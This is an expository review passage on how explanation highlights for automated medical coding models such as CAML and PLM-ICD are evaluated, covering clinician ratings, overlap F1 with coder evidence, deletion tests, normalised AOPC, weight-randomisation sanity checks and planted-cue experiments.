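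In the best-known early study, Mullenbach and colleagues tested CAML's attention weights by having one physician rate text snippets for 100 predicted codes sampled from the MIMIC-III test set. For each code, they took the four-word phrase that each of four methods scored highest and added five words of context on either side. The physician saw the code and its description, selected every snippet that adequately explained the code, and could mark the best ones as highly informative.

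| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression weights | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Attention did somewhat better than the other two trained models, but searching for words from the code's official description did about as well. The comparison slightly favored the word search, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where the summary shares no words with the description, about 12% of the total. With 100 codes and one physician, differences of a few points could also be due to chance. Even so, the physician found the word search's snippets about as informative as those from the model's attention, although the search didn't use the coding model at all, so a good rating can't show that a highlight is faithful.

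Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) also collected ratings, in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*. According to Li and colleagues, annotators rated the text for each predicted code as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. Kim and colleagues trained a simpler model to imitate a transformer coding model, a technique called knowledge distillation. They then compared the simpler model's explanations with the transformer's attention, and attention gave the better evidence. They considered the system's predictions more accurate than those of human coders, but concluded that it still needed professional coders to work with it.

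### Overlap with evidence spans

To score a highlight against evidence spans, a program counts the tokens that both the tool and the coder marked (true positives, TP), those that only the tool marked (false positives, FP) and those that only the coder marked (false negatives, FN). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

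Suppose a tool explains I48.91 in the invented summary by highlighting "fibrillation" in both places and "amiodarone" in the medication list. A coder has marked "atrial fibrillation" in both places. Counting each word as one token, the tool highlighted three tokens and the coder marked four, with two in common. Precision is 2/3 (67%), recall is 2/4 (50%), and F1 is 4/7 (57%).

The same highlight gets very different scores if the coder marks the summary differently or the program uses another matching rule:

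| What the coder marked | Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mentions | Same token, same place | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| First mention only | Same token, same place | 33% | 50% | 40% |
| First mention only | Same word anywhere | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both mentions and "amiodarone" | Same token, same place | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Both mentions | Whole span, same place | 0% | 0% | 0% |

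Cheng and colleagues scored explanation methods on MDACE in four ways, matching either tokens or whole spans to the coders' evidence, and either in the same place or anywhere in the document. They allowed matches anywhere because their inpatient coders had stopped at the first adequate piece of evidence. Their best method, attention trained on evidence spans, had an F1 of 43.0% for tokens in the same place, 56.8% for tokens anywhere and 27.8% for whole spans in the same place.

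Cheng and colleagues also ran the trained attention model on all the types of note that coders may use, not just discharge summaries. Ignoring position raised precision from 37% to 69% for the inpatient charts, but only from 33% to 41% for the professional-fee charts, where coders had tried to mark all the evidence. The difference shows how much the coders' instructions matter. Many of the apparent errors in the inpatient charts were probably the right words in a place the coder hadn't marked. The looser rule also allows some bad matches. In Cheng and colleagues' example, "hr" can mean "hour" in one place and "heart rate" in another.

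Whole-span matching errs in the other direction by being too strict. In a sample of 50 outputs, the model exactly reproduced 30 of 33 one-token spans but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For instance, it highlighted only "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease". A reviewer would find the right line from that one word, but it counts as a failure in the span score.

A program also needs a rule for turning scores into highlights. Cheng and colleagues, and later Edin and colleagues, tried different thresholds on separate annotated documents and kept the one with the best token F1. So even methods that need no marked evidence for training use some to decide how much to highlight. Beckh and colleagues note that this step is important for matching highlights to what people prefer. A hospital without annotations would have to guess the threshold, and its results could be much worse than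 the published ones.

### From F1 to a useful highlight

An F1 score is useful for ranking methods, but it is hard to tell from an F1 of 43% whether a coder would find the right sentence. Beckh and colleagues therefore sorted highlights into five groups, on the assumption that it is often enough to draw the coder's eye to the right area:

- **Exact match:** the tool highlighted the marked tokens and nothing else.
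- **Proximate match:** it highlighted at least one token in every marked span, and any extra tokens were within a window of ten tokens.
- **Partial match:** it highlighted some marked text, but missed a span completely or also highlighted something further away.
- **No match:** it highlighted only text that the coder hadn't marked.
- **Empty:** no token scored above the threshold.

The evaluation used AttInGrad highlights from two of Edin and colleagues' trained models, on a test set with 586 evidence spans. The better model's highlights included at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. The model almost never left a code without a highlight.

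Two members of the team then reread the cases with no match and judged whether the highlighted words meant the same as the marked ones, as "obese" and "obesity" do. They accepted 46% of these cases for the better model and 53% for the other. If those judgements are right, the better model pointed to relevant words in nearly 90% of cases. But the two judges had only basic medical knowledge. They also compared the words without context, so they would have accepted "hypertension" even from a sentence that ruled it out. Beckh and colleagues call for experts to repeat the assessment.

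The 80% figure also has no penalty for highlighting too much. A tool that highlighted the whole summary would always include a correct token. The proximate category is stricter, but a drug name six tokens from the diagnosis still falls inside its window.

The models sometimes highlighted drugs as well as diagnoses. They picked out "ACE", which refers to a class of blood-pressure drugs, along with "hypertension", and the antiviral "acyclovir" along with "shingles". For a depressive disorder, they highlighted "anxiety" as well as "depression". Beckh and colleagues argue that a drug the patient took before admission may indicate a disease but shouldn't be the main explanation, and that a drug given after the diagnosis doesn't explain it. A reviewer who also sees "shingles" can ignore "acyclovir". But the drug name is a warning sign for someone assessing the model, and overlap scores can't show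 how much the model relies on it.

Some other failures have simpler causes. The models missed the capitalized "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which their software had split into nine fragments. They could also highlight only "pirin" in "aspirin", so Beckh and colleagues suggest that tools highlight whole words. The models also often highlighted the same diagnosis several times, which lowers precision when a coder marked it only once. Model confidence was a poor guide to match quality. The better model's probability averaged 0.61 for exact matches and 0.47 for cases with no match, but it varied widely within both groups.

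### When 200 tokens are enough for the model

Li and colleagues tested three coding models for both faithfulness and plausibility, and the results seem to contradict each other. The models were CAML, PLM-ICD and LAAT, the earlier model whose attention layer PLM-ICD borrowed. For the faithfulness test, they took the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights, which made up between 13% and 17% of an average summary. They ran each model with only these tokens, then with everything except them. The table shows precision on the model's eight most probable codes, in percent, for the full list of codes in MIMIC-IV:

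| Model | Full summary | Only the top 200 tokens | Without the top 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 66.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| LAAT | 69.0 | 60.5 | 18.7 |
| PLM-ICD | 69.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 |

PLM-ICD lost only about a tenth of its precision when given only the 200 tokens, and nearly half when given the text without them. (The paper's text gives the first loss as 25%, but its detailed results show about 10%.) By both measures, these tokens contain much of what the model needs for its most confident predictions. They are less adequate for rare codes, and macro-F1 fell from 19.7 to 6.7 when the model had only these tokens.

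The differences between the models are harder to interpret. LAAT depended most on its top tokens, which would normally suggest more faithful attention. But Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD lost less performance because its pretraining helps it extract information from the remaining text. If so, the test partly measures how well each model handles damaged input. A comparison with 200 random tokens would have helped separate the two effects.

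For plausibility, Li and colleagues compared the same attention highlights with the evidence in RD-IV-10, their own annotated dataset. They included two other sources of highlights. One was an existing dataset in which terms in the notes are linked to a clinical vocabulary, SNOMED CT, which they converted to ICD codes. The other was a set of general language models, now superseded, which received the summary and one code at a time and had to list the passages related to it. These are the results for 64 summaries, counting a match anywhere in the document:

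| Source of highlights | Tokens highlighted | Precision, % | Recall, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked terms | 4,292 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 18,935 | 26.7 | 61.9 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37,197 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 20,708 | 24.4 | 62.0 | 35.0 |
| CAML | 114,766 | 3.5 | 43.0 | 6.5 |
| LAAT | 121,292 | 3.9 | 50.4 | 7.2 |
| PLM-ICD | 120,777 | 4.8 | 56.4 | 8.8 |

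Li and colleagues concluded that the coding models' highlights don't align with human explanations. They left PLM-ICD's highlights out of their illustration of one summary because the highlights looked too random to them. Yet PLM-ICD's recall was 56%, not far below Gemini 2 Flash's 62%. Its precision was much lower because it highlighted more than six times as many tokens.

The linked terms scored badly for another reason. The conversion often produced a different code from the hospital's. In one record, it treated every "fall" as evidence for the repeated-falls code, while the hospital had used a code for slipping or tripping. Li and colleagues therefore think the score understates how good these terms are.

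### Why the F1 was 8.8% and not 40%

Edin and colleagues reported an F1 of 36.6% for attention and 41.5% for AttInGrad, using a modified PLM-ICD. Most of the gap between those figures and 8.8% probably comes from the number of highlighted tokens. The human annotators had marked 10,269 tokens by PLM-ICD's way of counting. Even if all of them had been among the 120,777 that PLM-ICD highlighted, F1 would have been

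$$\frac{2 \times 10{,}269}{120{,}777 + 10{,}269} \approx 16\%$$

So 8.8% is a little over half of the highest possible score. This result matches a setting in which the model highlighted the top 10% of tokens. With exactly 200 tokens per code, F1 was about 8.5%. In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, cutting the highlights from 200 tokens to 50 raised PLM-ICD's F1 from 6% to 12%, even though the ranking of the tokens hadn't changed. Edin and colleagues chose a threshold that gave the best F1, so their tool highlighted far fewer tokens.

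The density of the annotations also affects the score, and whether denser annotations raise or lower it depends on how many tokens a tool highlights. RD-IV-10 has about 13 marked tokens per code, and the inpatient part of MDACE has fewer than three. If a tool highlights three tokens for a code and all three are correct, its F1 can approach 100% on MDACE but is only 2 × 3/(3 + 13), or about 38%, on RD-IV-10. If a tool always highlights 200 tokens, its F1 can't exceed about 12% on RD-IV-10 or 3% on MDACE when tokens must match in the same place. Li and colleagues' fixed-length highlights therefore score higher on RD-IV-10 than they would on MDACE.

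The 8.8% figure comes from the most lenient of the four matching rules, so strict matching doesn't explain why it is low. PLM-ICD's F1 was 4.3% when tokens had to match in the same place and 0.5% when whole spans had to match. Chance is another possible cause, because Li and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, and Edin and colleagues had found large differences between seeds.

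A perfect tool would not necessarily score 100% either, because human annotators disagree. Two people with medical degrees annotated RD-IV-10. The first marked all 150 summaries, and the second checked some of the codes in 13 of them. Their token-level F1 against each other was 53%. The second annotator marked about 80% of the tokens the first had chosen, but also marked many others. Gemini 2 Flash's 37% looks much closer to human performance when compared with 53% rather than 100%, although the two figures come from different samples and possibly different matching rules.

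The top 10% of tokens in PLM-ICD's ranking contained 32% of the tokens that people had marked, counting only matches in the same place, whereas a random 10% would contain about 10%. This also explains much of the apparent contradiction with the faithfulness test. The 200 tokens can include enough of the diagnoses to preserve the model's best predictions and still be mostly text that no coder would mark. They are a poor highlight to show a reviewer, but the model may still have used the evidence that people use.

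### What raises agreement

Gemini scored higher, but the text it selected can't explain why PLM-ICD proposed a code. Gemini received the code in its instructions and looked for text to support it. Like the word search in Mullenbach and colleagues' study, it can produce plausible evidence without access to the coding model.

Li and colleagues also gave Gemini 2 Flash examples of human annotations for five common codes. For I48.91 (unspecified atrial fibrillation), its F1 rose from 35% to 56%. Precision rose from 21% to 41%, while recall fell from 95% to 92%. The examples seem mainly to have made the model highlight less text. This test had only 11 summaries, but the pattern was similar for high blood pressure, which had 55.

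Some of the examples were poor evidence by the American coding rules. Those for atrial fibrillation included "Digoxin", a heart drug, and "Troponinemia", a raised level of a protein that indicates heart damage. Those for long-term use of anticoagulants included "aspirin" and "Plavix", which are antiplatelet drugs and belong under other codes. If a model learned to copy these choices, its evidence would match the annotators' more closely but be less sound.

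Gemini's highlights can also serve as training data for smaller models. Li and colleagues first added them to PLM-ICD's training to shift its attention weights towards the same text. F1 against human evidence rose only from 12.2% to 13.2% with 50 highlighted tokens, and coding accuracy hardly changed.

They then trained a named-entity recogniser, which labels each token with a code or as irrelevant. After training on 5,000 summaries, it reached a token F1 of 27%, compared with 31% for Gemini and 12% for PLM-ICD. On whole spans in the same place, it scored 27% and Gemini scored 18%. It was worse at coding, especially for the less common codes in the test, with a macro-F1 of 53% compared with 61% for a PLM-ICD trained on the smaller dataset. A hospital that chose its model by agreement with annotators could therefore end up with one that codes less accurately.

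### A wrong code with a convincing highlight

High agreement with clinicians or coders supports only the claim that, when a code applies to the patient, the tool usually highlights text that people would cite for it. These highlights can save a coder from searching. Evidence datasets cover only codes that apply, so Beckh and colleagues could score highlights for codes that the model had correctly predicted or missed, but not for codes it had wrongly proposed.

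A reviewer needs to judge the highlights for codes the model proposes, but overlap scores cover the codes the hospital assigned, whether or not the model proposed them. In their test, the better model had predicted the code in 374 of the 586 cases. The other 212, more than a third, concerned codes that no reviewer would see. About 38 of every 100 codes that PLM-ICD proposes on MIMIC-IV are not among the hospital's, and overlap scores leave out all the highlights for those codes. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many such codes there are.

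Beckh and colleagues also found that, across all 50 of Edin and colleagues' models, a model was more likely to have missed a code when it highlighted only a few words for it. This finding has the same limitation, because they measured recall, which covers only codes that belong to the record. It doesn't show that wrongly proposed codes have shorter highlights than correct ones, so it doesn't justify trusting a code more because its highlight is longer.

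The overlap score depends only on codes that apply, so it can miss large differences in how many wrong codes a reviewer approves. Suppose a model proposes 100 codes, 62 right and 38 wrong, and a reviewer approves every code with a convincing highlight. Suppose also that 80% of the right codes have one. If only 10% of the wrong codes do, the reviewer approves about 50 right codes and 4 wrong ones, so about 7% of the approved codes are wrong. If 60% of the wrong codes do, the reviewer approves about 23 of them, and nearly a third of the approved codes are wrong. The overlap score would be the same in both cases.

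Researchers could test highlights by asking coders whether each one justifies its code, mixing highlights for right and wrong codes without telling the coders which are which. They would then compare the acceptance rates for the two groups. A coder would first have to check the supposedly wrong codes against the full record, since Searle and colleagues found that hospitals leave out many codes that the discharge summary supports.

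An irrelevant highlight can help a reviewer catch a wrong code. If a tool proposes I48.91 and highlights a line break, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the code. If it proposes I10 and highlights "hypertension", the reviewer can reject the code on seeing the word "No" in the same sentence. Errors are harder to catch when the highlighted sentence doesn't reveal them. If another line of the invented summary described the atrial fibrillation as paroxysmal, the correct code would be I48.0, but the model might still propose I48.91 and highlight "Atrial fibrillation monitored on telemetry". The patient has that condition, a clinician would find the phrase convincing, and the model may have relied on it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to read the line that the tool didn't highlight.

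## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Determining whether the model relied on the highlighted text requires experiments on the model. Nobody knows beforehand which words a trained coding model uses, so researchers check things that would have to be true if the scores were faithful. For instance, removing high-scoring words should change the prediction, and changing the model should change the scores. Each check detects only some kinds of unfaithful scores.

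"Faithful" can also mean that one model's outputs correlate with another's. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) calls a simple linear model faithful to a variant of CAML because their outputs have a correlation of 0.79. But two models can predict the same codes and still rely on different words.

### Deletion curves

A deletion test removes tokens in the order of their scores and records the probability of the code after each removal. The average fall over all the steps is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a text of $N$ tokens,

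$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ p(x) - p(x \setminus r_{1:i}) \big]$$

where $r_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ tokens in the ranking. Removing the highest-scoring tokens first gives a version of comprehensiveness that covers the whole ranking instead of one cut-off. Removing the lowest-scoring tokens first gives a version of sufficiency, which should be low because unimportant tokens ought to make little difference.

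To keep the arithmetic short, take only four phrases from the invented summary and compare two rankings of them for the same model:

| Step | Ranking A removes | Probability | Ranking B removes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.90 | nothing | 0.90 |
| 1 | first mention of the diagnosis | 0.85 | "Discharge medications:" | 0.90 |
| 2 | second mention | 0.35 | first mention of the diagnosis | 0.85 |
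| 3 | "amiodarone" | 0.05 | second mention | 0.35 |
| 4 | "Discharge medications:" | 0.05 | "amiodarone" | 0.05 |

The falls for ranking A are 0.05, 0.55, 0.85 and 0.85, so its AOPC is 0.58. For ranking B they are 0, 0.05, 0.55 and 0.85, which gives 0.36. Ranking A therefore describes this model better. A deletion test can rule out a ranking when another scores clearly higher on the same model and record. A small fall at the first step is weaker evidence against a ranking, because the other mention remains in the record.

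AOPC depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, so a method could score the heading almost as high as the diagnosis without penalty, as long as the diagnosis ranked first. Other tests use the size of the scores. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, removes one group of features at a time and correlates each group's score with the change in output. It also removes random sets containing 20%, 40% or 60% of the groups. A related measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change. In the master's thesis *Feature Attribution for Automatic Medical Coding* (2022), Sauvant tried infidelity on medical coding and judged it suitable. Sauvant also found that integrated gradients couldn't readily be applied to the best coding model of the time.

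Diagnoses mentioned more than once in a note also complicate these tests. Suppose a model needs only one of two mentions, so its output drops from 1 to 0 only when both are removed. Removing either mention alone changes nothing, so a test of single removals requires both scores to be 0. Removing both changes the output by 1, so a test of pairs requires the scores to add up to 1. No pair of scores can pass both tests, so a failure here doesn't show that the method is bad. Passing a test can be just as uninformative. One common check is whether all the scores add up to the total change in output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, points out that this check is trivial for methods like integrated gradients, which guarantee the result by construction.

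### Why raw scores mislead across models

An AOPC of 0.45 sounds better than one of 0.40, but if the scores come from two different models the comparison may be meaningless. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models that each take four inputs, all set to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

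In a linear model, the correct score for each input is its coefficient, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ can both have perfect explanations. Yet the perfect ranking scores worse on $f_1$ than on $f_2$, with a comprehensiveness of 0.75 against 0.90 (higher is better) and a sufficiency of 0.50 against 0.35 (lower is better). The explanations are equally faithful, but $f_2$ depends mostly on one input, so its output drops sooner as the top-ranked inputs are removed.

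The highest comprehensiveness a ranking can reach also depends on how the model combines its inputs. In their example, the maximum is 0.60 when either of two inputs is enough to produce an effect and 0.925 when both are needed. A discharge summary that states the diagnosis twice resembles the first case, so even a perfect ranking would get a mediocre score on it.

The proposed remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could reach for this model and this text, and to place the actual score between them:

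$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Suppose a method scores 0.40 on a model where scores can range from 0.10 to 0.50. Its normalised score is (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 0.75. On another model it scores 0.45, but scores there can range from 0.30 to 0.80, so its normalised score is (0.45 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30. The method's raw score is higher on the second model, but its normalised score is much lower.

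Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is feasible for about a dozen tokens at most. For longer texts, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one token at a time and keeps only the $B$ most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about $B N^2$ runs of the model.

They tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models and five datasets of reviews, news and sentence pairs. On very short reviews, where they could compute the limits exactly, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They then ranked the models, and separately the methods, by raw and by normalised scores. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings on longer texts, where 1 means that normalising left the order unchanged:

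| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a model but often changed the ranking of models. The comparison of AttInGrad with attention in clinical coding therefore still holds, since it used the same trained models. The finding that attention had worse sufficiency after training on evidence spans is much less certain, because it comes from comparing differently trained models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their random seed.

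Some models remained harder to explain than others after normalising. On Yelp reviews, the best method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another, possibly because the second model combines words in ways that the attribution methods don't allow for, though nobody has confirmed this.

### Deletion tests on long records

Normalising took around ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens on an A100 processor, with a beam of five. A discharge summary of 2,000 tokens would need about 15 times as many runs, each on four times as much text, so a single code might take ten hours. Dividing the summary into 100 blocks might cut this to about 20 minutes. Both estimates assume that a beam of five is enough, as it was for most of the datasets. The news articles needed a beam of 1,000, for reasons that are still unclear.

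The scores are also less informative for longer texts. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues found that normalising made less difference on longer texts, and suspect this is because most tokens in a long text have no effect on the prediction. Suppose only ten of 2,000 tokens matter, and the probability falls once all ten are gone. A perfect ranking removes them in ten steps and gets 99.6% of the maximum score. A ranking that needs 100 steps still gets 95%, even though a reviewer would find its top 100 tokens nearly useless as a highlight, since 90 of them are irrelevant. For long records, it makes more sense to measure the fall in probability after removing the top 1% or 5% of tokens, as DeYoung and colleagues do, than to average over the entire ranking.

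Tests can also remove whole sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this for models that write text. It prompts the model with only the selected sentences, then with everything except them, and compares each new answer with the original. Both of its measures record how much of the original answer remains, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, the reverse of the convention for coding models. Sentence-level tests need less computation and leave more natural text, but they can't show whether the model used the diagnosis or the drug name when both are in the same sentence.

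### Masked records are unlike real ones

Deletion tests share a weakness with occlusion. The probability may fall because the model reacts oddly to masked text rather than because the evidence is gone.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this familiar objection needs a better argument. They say that, for any particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the fall in the prediction. But people who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. Ordinary training doesn't include masked text, so the model's response to it depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting values. The paper gives the extreme case of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared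 in training, so every explanation would depend on an arbitrary output.

The way a deletion test removes words can considerably affect its results. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy two kinds of transformer lost on two datasets. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or excluded them from attention. For one model on film reviews, setting the tokens' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token did. Cutting the words out and closing the gap lowered accuracy by up to about 5 points more than the best method did. A deletion test should therefore at least use the mask token or exclude the words from attention, and should do the same for every attribution method it compares.

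Their fuller remedy is to train the model on masked text. Each training batch contains every document twice, once whole and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left, under the same label. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points but raised it by up to 23 points on masked text. The differences between the kinds of replacement almost disappeared.

The explanation scores often got worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Hase and colleagues attribute such drops to the ordinary model's erratic behaviour on masked text, which makes it easier to find words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme. If they are right, the test itself produces part of the comprehensiveness reported for ordinary models.

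*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful only if the model's training covered the changes that the test makes and the scores predict the effects of those changes.

Applying the remedy to coding could do harm. If the random mask hides both mentions of atrial fibrillation and the label stays I48.91, the model learns to assign the code from whatever is left, which may be "amiodarone" or nothing relevant. The token masking that Edin and colleagues tried on coding models avoids most of this, because it doesn't hide the words that the model's predictions depend on. With either kind of masking, the tests then apply to the retrained model, so a hospital can't fix the problem this way without replacing the model it already uses.

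### When the method and the test both delete words

Occlusion scores each token by how much the model's predicted probability falls when that token is removed. It therefore gets a perfect result, whatever the model does, on any test that removes single tokens and checks whether the scores match the falls in probability. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that occlusion is the best possible method on two published measures. One is the rank correlation between scores and single-token effects, where occlusion got 1.00 on film reviews and LIME got 0.53. The other is how often removing the highest-scoring token changes the model's decision.

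Occlusion's advantage shrinks when the test differs more from the method. On comprehensiveness, which removes many tokens together, occlusion scored 0.51 and LIME 0.68. But it is also possible to optimize for comprehensiveness directly. Zhou and Shah used beam search to search for the ranking with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and reached a comprehensiveness of 0.74. On these short reviews, which averaged 19 words, the search was slightly faster than LIME.

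They argue that optimising the measure directly isn't cheating, because researchers who believe it captures faithfulness have little reason to use a method that doesn't optimise it. They also looked for signs that the search was exploiting quirks of the model. When they added random noise to the rankings, the search's scores declined only slightly faster than those of other methods and stayed the highest.

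Hase and colleagues found that, with a budget of about 1,000 runs, trying random sets of words and keeping the best one gave better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. If random search can find a small set of words that preserves the prediction, there may be many such sets, so a near-perfect sufficiency score doesn't show that the model used those particular words on the full text.

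AttInGrad never removes words, so its high comprehensiveness isn't circular. If LIME or the Masked Sampling Procedure beats it on a deletion test in a future comparison of coding models, some of the lead could come from the method's resemblance to the test. Using different replacements for the removed words in scoring and testing helps a little, for example mask tokens in scoring and neutral sentences from another record in testing. A stronger remedy is a test whose answer the explanation method cannot compute.

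### Scrambling the model's weights

If an attribution describes a trained model, it should change when someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For the weight test, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the highlights before and after. For the label test, they trained a second model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its highlights with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

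Plain gradients changed as they should when the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and a method built on it gave practically the same highlights with random weights. For a photograph of a bird, Guided Backpropagation's output resembled that of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Integrated gradients and input times gradient were harder to judge. The signs of their scores changed almost at once, but the bird was still recognisable after several rounds of randomisation, so a person looking at the picture would have been misled.

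Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* when they repeated the tests on a transformer that classifies film reviews. After they randomised its weights, the highlights from integrated gradients had almost no similarity to the originals. In images, the method multiplies the gradient by the brightness of each pixel, which carries the outline of the bird into the explanation. In text, it multiplies the gradient by the numbers in each token's vector and adds up the products, so positive and negative values can cancel.

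That reassurance may not extend to clinical coding. Edin and colleagues score each token by the length of its vector instead of the sum of its entries, so positive and negative entries don't cancel. Tokens with unusually large vectors could keep high scores regardless of the weights in the rest of the network. Rerunning the weight test on a coding model would show whether this happens, and requires no training or annotation.

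The weight test can rule out explanations that depend on the text alone. A search for words from the code's description would fail the test because it highlights "atrial fibrillation" whether or not the model works. A separate language model that receives the code would fail for the same reason.

Passing shows much less. A method that turned the model's weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because new weights would give new numbers. The result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these images, so a method that fails on one dataset may not fail on others.

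### Planting a cue

Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to rely on a word that they chose. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out the procedure for text classifiers:

1. Invent a token that doesn't occur in the data and decide which label it will indicate.
2. Copy some training documents, insert the token at random positions, and set the labels to match. The copies added 20% to the training data.
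3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new documents that contain the token. The first model should be almost perfect and the second no better than chance.
5. Check whether the attribution method ranks the token at the top.

The fourth step makes the answer trustworthy. The models trained on mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the new documents correctly, and the others classified 50% correctly. The first group could have predicted the label only from the planted token.

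They also planted cues that require two tokens. In one version, a token indicates the label only if a second token is present. In another, the label depends on which of the two comes first. The table shows the share of cue tokens that each method ranked at the top for IMDB film reviews, which at roughly 200 tokens are the longer of their two review sets:

| Method | Transformer: one token | Transformer: token in context | Transformer: ordered pair | Recurrent: one token | Recurrent: token in context | Recurrent: ordered pair |
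|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Input times gradient, summed | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The simplest method did best on the transformer but found only about half the tokens of the two-part cues in the recurrent model, so a good result for one kind of network is weak evidence about another. Even a small change, averaging the numbers in the gradient vector instead of taking its length, cut the transformer results to between 0.34 and 0.46. The coding comparison multiplies the gradient by the input and then takes the length. Bastings and colleagues didn't test that combination, so their figures don't transfer directly to the coding comparison.

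A coding version of the experiment could insert an invented word into summaries of patients without atrial fibrillation and add I48.91 to their codes. Some records could contain the word twice, to test which methods miss repeated evidence. Others could contain it far from any punctuation, to test whether attention shifts to the nearest comma. PLM-ICD processes text in 128-token segments, so a two-part cue could also be split between two of them.

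Testing a method on planted cues can rule it out for a given job. If a method can't find an invented word that fully determines a code, nobody should trust it to find a template heading that the model uses only occasionally. Success is less conclusive because planted cues are usually short and decisive. Zhou and Shah inserted single words such as "terrible" or "excellent" into film reviews with random labels, and LIME, occlusion and their own search found them perfectly. They then changed many ordinary words according to the label, for instance using "a" in one class and "the" in the other, so that about 27% of the words carried some information about the label. The best method found only 65% of the relevant words. Much of the evidence in a discharge summary may be spread out like this, especially for conditions that nobody states outright.

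This test requires at least one extra round of training, and its result applies to a model with an implanted behavior, not to the model the hospital runs.

### Agreement between methods and between retrained models

Running several methods on the same prediction is an easy check, and the methods can disagree sharply. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradients, the lowest from both input times gradient and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

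Disagreement between attribution methods is a reason to distrust any single highlight, but it doesn't show which method is wrong. Two methods can also differ because they measure different things, as removing one piece of text at a time and computing Shapley values do when a note repeats a diagnosis.

Agreement between attribution methods is stronger evidence when the methods work differently, as when a gradient method and a removal method both pick "fibrillation". Input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had almost identical scores on discharge summaries, but all three send a signal backwards through the same layers and could make the same mistakes.

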